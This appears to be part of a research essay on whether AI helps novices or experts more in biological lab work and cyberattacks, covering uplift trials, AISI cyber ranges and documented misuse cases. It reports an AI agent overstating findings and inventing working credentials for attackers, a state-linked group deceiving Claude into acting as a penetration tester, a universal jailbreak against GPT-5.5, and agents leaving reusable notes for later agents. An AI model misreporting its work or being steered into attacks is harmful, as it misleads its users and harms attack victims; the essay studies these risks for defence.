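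The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did in both groups. With so few completions, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. The result is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

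Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which treats AI's effect on each task as partly informative about its effect on the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimates 1.32, although fewer people finished with AI than without it. This estimate is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses data from tasks in which the AI group did better. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

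### More steps, no more completions

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts towards the first four. If AI only got a few more people to start, that could put its group ahead at every later step too. Hong and colleagues therefore also estimated, for each task, the probability that AI helped people progress further. These probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%, which makes some benefit likely in every task, but they don't measure its size.

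The AI group fell behind only at the last step of cloning. The milestone there required one nearly correct piece of DNA, and success required two without errors. Of the 22 people with AI who reached the milestone, 12 succeeded, compared with 14 of the 18 who had only the internet. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. AI may also have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, and they would be less likely to finish even if AI didn't hinder them.

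In growing cells, the AI group's lead widened from 11 percentage points at the milestone to 14 at the end, which looks more like what RAND called "execution" uplift in its hacking trial. In cloning, the AI group led by 5 points at the milestone but trailed by 3 at the end, which looks more like "onboarding". This difference is consistent with the models' frequent errors in cloning.

AI therefore helped most with a step that more than half of the novices could already do, and did little for the cloning step that stopped most of them. Even if the cell-growing result is entirely real, AI raised success at that step by only a quarter. If nothing else changed, the share of novices completing the core sequence would also rise by a quarter at most, from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

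The same help could be worth much more to someone who already has most of the other skills. In the internet group, the number of people who completed the core sequence was about 12% of the number who grew cells successfully. A 13.6-point improvement in growing cells would therefore raise the average novice's chance of completing the sequence by about 1.6 points. For a person with a 72% chance of doing everything else, the same improvement would add nearly 10 points. That person might be a molecular biologist who is good at cloning but has never grown cells, which is closer to Kim's idea of someone with a single missing skill than to a complete beginner. A virologist who already grows cells every week would gain almost nothing from the help.

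The finding that people with AI completed more steps but did not finish more tasks is central to this subject because both sides expect it. On the novice view, AI has removed the barriers to starting, but eight weeks was too short for novices to turn the extra progress into finished work. On the expert view, novices cannot do the remaining steps, so more time would change little. A longer trial could help to separate the two explanations, as could one that gave the same AI help to people who already knew how to clone.

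The number of people who completed all three tasks also supports the earlier doubt about multiplying the chances of success at separate steps. Only people who had grown cells successfully could go on to virus production. Allowing for that, if success at cloning were independent of success at the other two tasks, the expected number completing all three would be about 1.7 in the internet group and 2.2 in the AI group. The actual numbers were five and four, evidently because a few capable people succeeded at several tasks.

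Even these nine people had not carried out a whole project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and scored the tasks separately, so nobody had to use their own cloned DNA in the next task. The remaining gap for a real attacker would be larger than the trial suggests. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and Active Site calls its results a "snapshot" for comparison with later results.

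### Ten people and a second try

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which shows where novices failed and what happened when they tried again. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

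Nine of the ten people passed the first day. Most failures came on the second day, when three of the five people with AI passed but only one of the four remaining people without it did. All four who reached the third day passed it. With only ten people, though, chance alone would give the AI group a lead of at least three finishers to one about 26% of the time.

Those who failed could try once more, and by the end four people with AI and three without it had finished. On these numbers, AI mainly saved people a second attempt. That would matter a lot to an attacker who had materials for only one try, and much less to one who could repeat the work cheaply. However, biologists gave people who were stuck some guidance before they tried again, which probably helped the internet-only group catch up.

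The researchers found the protein in samples from only five of the seven participants who finished all three days. Three of the five were in the AI group and two were in the internet group. A score based on completed steps would have given all seven full marks.

The researchers recommend dividing future trials into segments, so that a person who fails one part can still attempt the next. More novices would then reach the late steps, which few reached in either the hacking trials or the Active Site trial. The researchers also want tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because their own task was too easy to show much uplift. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished even with AI.

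### Bigger gains on paper

Novices benefit much more from AI when the task ends with a written answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

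Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's success rate under this odds ratio of 4.7 depends on how often people succeed without AI. If 1% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be about 4.5%. It would be 34% if 10% of the internet group succeeded, and 76% if 40% did.

A feasible protocol is still only partial help to someone who cannot carry it out. AISI scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It has tested some of these protocols in a laboratory, which shows that the instructions can work but not that a novice could follow them. The UK government (2025) described the tests in the report as controlled tests and not real-world use.

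The same report mentions internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site compared heavy and light AI users on growing cells and found no such link. More motivated people may simply use AI more, so the extra use may not have caused the success in AISI's studies. Active Site's participants may also have needed something that is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

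*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered only work that people can do on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer problems, mostly one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

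Novices with AI were accurate just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without it. That makes them about 3.4 times as accurate, though they were still wrong more than four times out of five. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On a virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. No expert used AI, so the comparison cannot show whether AI would have raised an expert's score more than a novice's.

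AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others. Everyone had received the published paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If they are right, some of the novices' gain on other tasks came from finding sources that a specialist would already know, as the novice view would predict.

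### When the user makes the answer worse

On several tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. The table compares the novices' scores with those of the models working alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
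| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

In molecular biology, the best model was right 49.2% of the time, about twice as often as the novices who had AI, who were right 25.3% of the time. If a model is right with probability m, and the user keeps a right answer with probability a and fixes a wrong one with probability r, the final answer is right with probability ma + (1 − m)r. If the novices used this model's answers and could fix 5% of the wrong ones, they must have kept only about 46% of the right ones.

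This probably overstates how many right answers the novices discarded, because they used several models, not always the best one, and may have asked questions that led to worse answers. Either way, much of what the AI could have contributed never reached the final answer. The earlier calculation had novices spoiling one correct step in ten, and the true rate may therefore be higher.

About 83% of participants tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. But checking only helps if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Deferring helps only when the model is more reliable than the user's corrections. It would not have helped the novices in the Active Site trial, whose models often got the DNA sequences wrong.

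Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table on which the novices did better than the best model. However, a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%, so AI made them somewhat better judges of their own answers. But even with AI, someone who acted in a laboratory only when completely certain would start from a wrong answer more often than not.

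Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a malicious user more than a refusal does, by leading them to pursue an approach that won't work. This defence would work best against the least skilled users.

An AI agent that does the computer work itself would avoid the losses caused by a user's poor judgement. It would help novices most, because they lose the most by interfering, but they would still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

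### How much do trained biologists gain?

The closest thing to a laboratory comparison by skill is a side analysis in the Active Site trial, whose participants were all novices. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect varied with biology experience, but only for growing cells. AI multiplied the average participant's odds of success by about 1.8. For someone with one standard deviation more experience, the estimate was about 1.2, which suggests that AI helped less experienced participants more. But the uncertainty around that lower estimate runs from about 0.6 to 2.4, so AI might instead have helped the more experienced participants more.

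OpenAI made a more direct comparison, using written plans, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and the rest with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. Experts gained more on both measures, as the expert view predicts, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

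The difference between the two groups is even less certain than the gains. The observed difference in accuracy gains was 0.63 points, and its standard error would be about 0.8 points if half of each group had AI and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the study is a poor guide to what either group would gain today.

More recent evidence on experts comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and their tests of it. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports on 33 biologists with PhD-level training who wrote plans for virology work and for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. The assessors did not judge even the best plans fully viable. The 2025 card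 for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that PhD-level participants did 1.97 times as well with AI as without it on a virus-reconstruction task.

Experts also made progress on paper without producing a complete plan. A score of 0.64 is partial credit, not a 64% chance of success. The written test does not show whether the same experts could have found and repaired the remaining errors in a laboratory. Failed experiments would have exposed some of those errors, so the test may underestimate what experts could do with an incomplete plan.

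People with expertise in biology can still miss an AI's mistakes. In a small study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2025), biologists with graduate training used AI to predict the consequences of a type of organism they had not studied. They did slightly worse than those without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant, and false claims by the AI misled some of them. Like the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo, they were working outside their own field.

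Anthropic's experts gained 27 percentage points and Zhang and colleagues' novices gained about 12, while the novices' score rose by a factor of 3.4 and the experts' by a factor of 1.7. That matches the ten-step model, in which experts usually gain more in absolute terms and novices more in relative terms. But the two results are hard to compare, because the experts earned marks for parts of a plan, the novices mostly answered test questions, and the two groups used different models. If the novices had attempted the experts' task, they might have gained almost nothing, or more than the experts did.

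## What does an attack that an AI agent leaves unfinished show?

When an AI agent carries out an attack itself, the user's main problem is that the agent may stop too early. If it stops after 16 steps of a 32-step attack, the user might need years of hacking experience to get any further, or might only need to restart the agent.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including some that used agents.

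### Restarting, redirecting and finishing by hand

Restarting a run takes very little skill. The user has to notice that the agent has stopped, and then relaunch it or pay for more computing.

Redirecting an agent takes more judgement, because an agent that keeps trying a hopeless approach can look busy. Sometimes the user only has to tell it to try something else, as the developer of BoxPwnr did at NeuroGrid, and a novice can do that. But suggesting the right alternative takes about as much knowledge as asking a chatbot a good question.

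Finishing the attack by hand is the hardest option, because the user needs the skill for each remaining step. Even an expert may find it quicker to start again than to work out what the agent has done.

Some failures are easy to fix only for a person who understands the whole attack. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Researchers can clear those errors by resetting a simulated network and restarting the agent, but a real network keeps whatever changes the agent made.

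### What an average of 16 steps hides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones" to simulate a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

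| Model | Reported | Runs finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten runs give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range that the earlier one could not complete, so the improvement is probably real. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's total as 2 of 10, one fewer than AISI's May figure.

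The average step count combines finished and unfinished runs. Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, which left about 14 to go, compared with only 10 if calculated from the overall average.

An average also doesn't show how widely the stopping points vary. Suppose one agent always stops after step 16, while another stops after step 4 in half of its runs and after step 28 in the other half. Both average 16 steps. The table shows the chance that a user who takes over a random run will finish it by hand. As in the ten-step model, a novice succeeds at each remaining step with probability 0.3 and an expert with probability 0.9.

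| User | Every run stops after step 16 | Half stop after step 4, half after step 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 in a billion | 0.4% |
| Expert | 19% | 35% |

The variation between runs nearly doubles the expert's chance of success and multiplies the novice's by about a million, because almost all the novice's successes come from runs that leave only four steps. A user who can launch several runs and continue the best one has an even higher chance. AISI's charts show the best and worst runs as well as the average, and the best run is a better guide than the average to what a patient attacker could start from.

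It also matters whether runs tend to stop in the same place. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and its unfinished runs would average about 12 steps. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply that it finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of its ten. Both results suggest that a later stretch of the attack may be harder. The evidence is weak, because a model with a 22% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

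The computing budget could produce the same pattern. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A run that uses up its budget after step 18 may have been able to continue with more tokens.

A record of where each run stopped would help tell these explanations apart. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones. If an agent's runs stop at many different milestones, another attempt may well get further. If they all stop just before the same milestone, and a larger budget makes no difference, the user needs a person or another system that can do that part.

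An agent can get stuck on the less specialised parts of an attack. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking control systems. GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An agent stuck there might have gained more from someone with general hacking skills than from a control-system specialist. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

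### A harder network, with nothing left unfinished

Later models have gone much further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 out of 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure problem cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

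Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

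Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned. Even so, one developer's models went from never finishing this range to finishing it in every run. A threat model that relies on the steps one model doesn't complete can become outdated when the next model is released.

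### RAND repeats its hacking trial with agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the whole set cost less than $20. People with chatbots had almost never finished the harder ones, even in eight hours.

The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Their only other help was dealing with hung processes, which was close to restarting a run. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. Some non-technical people may still find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help them.

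The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because researchers who already knew the challenges ran the agents. They knew that each challenge had a solution, so they had less reason to give up on a slow run, and they could more easily spot a false claim of success. A novice with a real target has neither advantage. This probably matters little when an agent solves a challenge within an hour, but it could matter much more when a run takes days and may never succeed. A trial in which novices ran the agents would measure the difference.

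### When a second system continues the work

In RAND's retest, one AI model built on progress that another model had made, which saved time and money. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes something similar in a separate AISI test, where an agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them.

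This weakens the expert view, because a novice who cannot supply the missing steps may be able to pay for another system to supply them.

Continuing an unfinished run can make an attack much more likely to succeed than starting again. Suppose an agent finishes 30% of its runs on a 32-step attack, and every step is equally hard. If each run starts from the beginning, the chance of at least one success is 51% after two runs and 66% after three. If each run continues from where the last one stopped, the chances are 65% and 87%. The same model could do all of the runs, provided its failures are random.

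Switching to a different model is most useful when the first always fails at the same step. If one model can never do step 17 and another can never do step 9, neither can finish the attack alone, but the second can complete it from where the first stopped. If both fail at step 17, switching doesn't help. Models from different developers may well share weaknesses, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower.

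An attacker can also wait for a better model, and for some unfinished attacks the wait may be only a few months. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

A failed attack may be more dangerous for defenders than it looks. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if an organisation only partly repairs its systems after a break-in, another agent may be able to exploit them faster and more cheaply. Responsibility would also be harder to establish, because different attackers might have started and finished the attack.

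### Does the dispute end once agents can finish?

If an agent completes the whole task for anyone who asks, novices gain the most, as they did in the ten-step model once the AI covered the last step. For RAND's challenges, the dispute over who gains most is largely settled. When agents finish only some of their runs, the attacker's skill can matter more.

Suppose an agent finishes 30% of its runs, and an expert can complete half of the runs it leaves unfinished while a novice can complete none. On a single run, the expert succeeds 65% of the time and the novice 30%. If each can make five attempts, the expert has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once and the novice has an 83% chance, so retrying cuts the expert's advantage from 35 percentage points to about 16.

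Retries are less useful when defenders can respond to failed attempts. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out permanently, the chance of ever succeeding is at most 46% for the novice and 79% for the expert, however many attempts they make.

AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh cautioning that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A novice's best targets are likely to be organisations whose networks nobody monitors closely.

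A real attack also includes work that the tests leave out. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. Mathur quotes AISI's point that a real attacker would have to get that access and then avoid or outpace any defenders. OpenAI likewise says GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit new security flaws without step-by-step guidance if it has "the right tools and access". AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so it is unclear how many novices could manage the parts the tests left out.

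AISI also switched off the Astra models' safeguards against misuse, which an attacker would have to get around. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of bypassing the safeguards) for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Finding a jailbreak may take expertise, but a novice can copy a published one.

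Agents still fail on many harder targets, and the original dispute continues over those. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts could still benefit most from unfinished work on the other 140. With each new model, the attacker's skill is likely to matter little for more targets.

Biology is further from that point, because much of the remaining work is physical. CSIS wrote in August 2026 that AI could not yet replace the biological materials and physical experiments needed to make a pathogen. One AI system can correct another's written plan, but a failed experiment may leave nothing for a second system to continue.

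## Who has gained from AI help in recorded attacks?

Both skilled and unskilled attackers have used AI in real attacks, but the records don't show which group gained more. They suggest that less skilled attackers can now reach many more targets with weak defenses, while skilled groups work faster and on more targets at once. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies and security firms that investigate misuse. Unlike any trial, their cases involve real victims and people who chose to break the law, but they include no comparable attackers who worked without AI.

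### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques.

Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, which is part of preparing an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network they had already broken into. For most of these users, AI mainly helped with the early steps of an attack. They may have done the later steps by hand or with other tools, or never reached them. Anthropic may also have banned some users while they were still writing malware, in which case the record would show only their preparation.

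The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic thinks the gap is small because AI now does technical work that less skilled people could not do themselves. That is plausible, but there is no figure from before AI to compare the gap with. A novice who asks for help with 16 techniques may also fail to make most of them work.

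Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, other intelligence about the user, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user had tools that could automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

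Anthropic designed this score and applied it to its own users, and Claude graded their skill from their prompts and use of tools. Claude could underrate an expert who delegates a task in one short sentence, or overrate a novice who pastes in a plan from another AI.

Guru and colleagues took skill out of the total score and found that graded skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest, accounting for about 8% of its variation. They conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets from AI. But the score measures risk rather than uplift, so an expert who would have succeeded without AI can still score highly. Errors in the skill grades would also hide part of any real relationship. If only half of the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28.

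The share of users scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of this rise. Some may also come from improvements in Claude rather than changes in attackers' skills or aims, because the score counts how far the model could enable the harm.

The researchers also saw users' requests change in the second half of the year. More people with low or medium skill asked for help with live operations inside a victim's network, and more specialists used AI to build attack tools.

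### A state-linked group had to check its agent's claims

One attacker, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company found the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

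The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data.

People stepped in at a few important points. They approved the move from scanning to attacking, decided whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and chose which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

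Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The case fits the argument that experts gain more because they can catch and fix an AI's errors, although Anthropic does not say how many errors the operators caught. Some of the checking would have taken little skill, since anyone can try a password and see that it fails, but recognising that a supposedly secret finding is already public takes more knowledge.

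Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six. A well-resourced state group would probably have broken into some of these targets without AI, so its clearest gain was scale. The AI agent could work on several organisations at once and, at its peak, made several requests per second.

Anthropic warned that less experienced groups might now be able to run similar attacks, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. But the group had also built its own software to coordinate the agents, which a novice would have struggled to do in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that public frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the same coordination.

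### A less skilled attacker and 600 weak targets

A much less capable attacker succeeded by choosing easier targets. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day.

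The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and produce commands. In several organisations, the attacker stole the network's complete database of login details.

AWS rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but could not repair a failed attack or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. Their notes describe repeated attempts that failed because the victim had already fixed the relevant flaw or closed the necessary connection. For one victim, they concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected". When they met better defences, they usually moved to another target.

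At one point, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that their existing tools could not. AWS found that plans like this contained technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan.

The size of the remaining gap therefore depends on the target as well as the user. Suppose AI can take a novice through a complete attack on one network in 1,000, but no others. The novice will almost certainly fail to break into one particular network, but should expect 600 successes from trying 600,000 networks, without becoming more skilled. The operators of GTG-1002 were less free to switch targets because they had chosen specific organisations to spy on.

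AWS believes that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. The variety of custom software supports that view, but criminals were already scanning the internet for weak systems before AI, so some of these break-ins might have happened anyway. The campaign shows that an attacker of modest ability can do a lot of damage with AI, but how much AI added is much less certain.

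AWS could describe the failures in such detail because the attacker left plans, notes and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker would not have left this evidence, so investigators tend to learn most about attackers who make basic mistakes.

### Few resources do not always mean little skill

Google's threat intelligence group published a broader survey, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, in September 2026. It covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. In the main example, a financially motivated attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign in less than six hours. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker stole thousands of login details. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed technical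 problems without manual help.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes AI as a way for attackers to reach a scale normally associated with larger, better-resourced groups. The attacker it identifies, TeamPCP, had been attacking widely used sources of open-source software since March and had written its own malware. Google expected other criminals to copy the group's methods. TeamPCP may have far fewer resources than a government, but its members are clearly not novices, so the case is better evidence that AI can replace staff than that it can replace skill.

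Google also found that the cost of the best models and powerful computers was one of the main barriers for attackers who wanted to use AI. That should favour well-funded groups, unless poorer attackers can steal access. In the cases Anthropic published in September, some did so by finding the secret keys that businesses use to connect to AI services. The business then pays for the attacker's AI use, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

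A lone French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used AI agents to get into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI can turn low-level activists into advanced threats. But the activist had built a custom scanner to find stolen keys, and it is hard to tell how much of that work came from the AI. It is therefore unclear whether this person was a novice or already a competent programmer.

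Another case involved attackers who seem to have had intermediate skill. Anthropic linked a Chinese-speaking espionage operation to a small group that included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. They set up AI agents to search for new flaws in security products, which is normally work for specialists, and one of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

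Expert groups gained too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it. Skilled operators already knew how to do this by hand, so the AI mainly made the work faster. As a result, each new detection method protected defenders for less time.

Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The cases therefore show what some people can achieve with AI, but give little evidence of how often others try the same thing and fail.

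Google's next survey, in November, described similar targets. It found that both criminals and state groups were increasingly using ready-made attack frameworks, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. These frameworks are easy to start using, but they mostly exploit simple weaknesses and leave plenty of evidence for defenders. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Like the FortiGate campaign, this suggests that a less skilled attacker gains most where defences are poor.

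### Attackers and outcomes missing from the records

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and their chance of detecting it may depend on the attacker's skill. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse an AI service, and the company catches 60% of the novices but only 10% of the experts. Its records will contain 600 novices and 10 experts, a ratio of 60 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1. If the company then publishes only its ten most striking cases, experts might make up most of the list. Readers could therefore conclude that most of the attackers were novices or that most were experts, depending on which records they saw. People who run open-weight models on their own computers may not appear in either set of records, because they have no account for the company to ban.

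Uplift depends on what attackers could have done without AI, which even a complete list of attackers would not show. If GTG-50029 could have entered two of the 14 organisations without AI, the AI added 12, but if they could have entered ten, it added four. A true novice would have had almost no chance alone, so nearly every success counts as uplift. Estimating uplift therefore requires judging skill correctly, and AWS's judgement is unusually convincing because it rests on the attacker's own record of failures.

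Attackers who use AI are also becoming harder to compare with those who don't. Hultquist said in September that people could assume all attackers were using AI in some way and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, investigators will find few current attackers who work without AI. Comparing today's attackers with those of several years ago would not isolate the effect of AI, because targets, defences and other hacking tools have also changed.

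The records also seldom show whether an attack reached its final goal. An AI company can see a request for malware without knowing whether anyone used the malware, which is why Anthropic's risk score includes potential as well as actual consequences. In the FortiGate campaign, AWS confirmed that the attacker stole passwords and tried to reach backup systems, which is often a step towards demanding a ransom, but it did not report that any victim paid. An AI agent's own account of its progress isn't reliable evidence either, since Claude falsely told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained working passwords.

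## Which attacker should a threat model assume when progress is partial?

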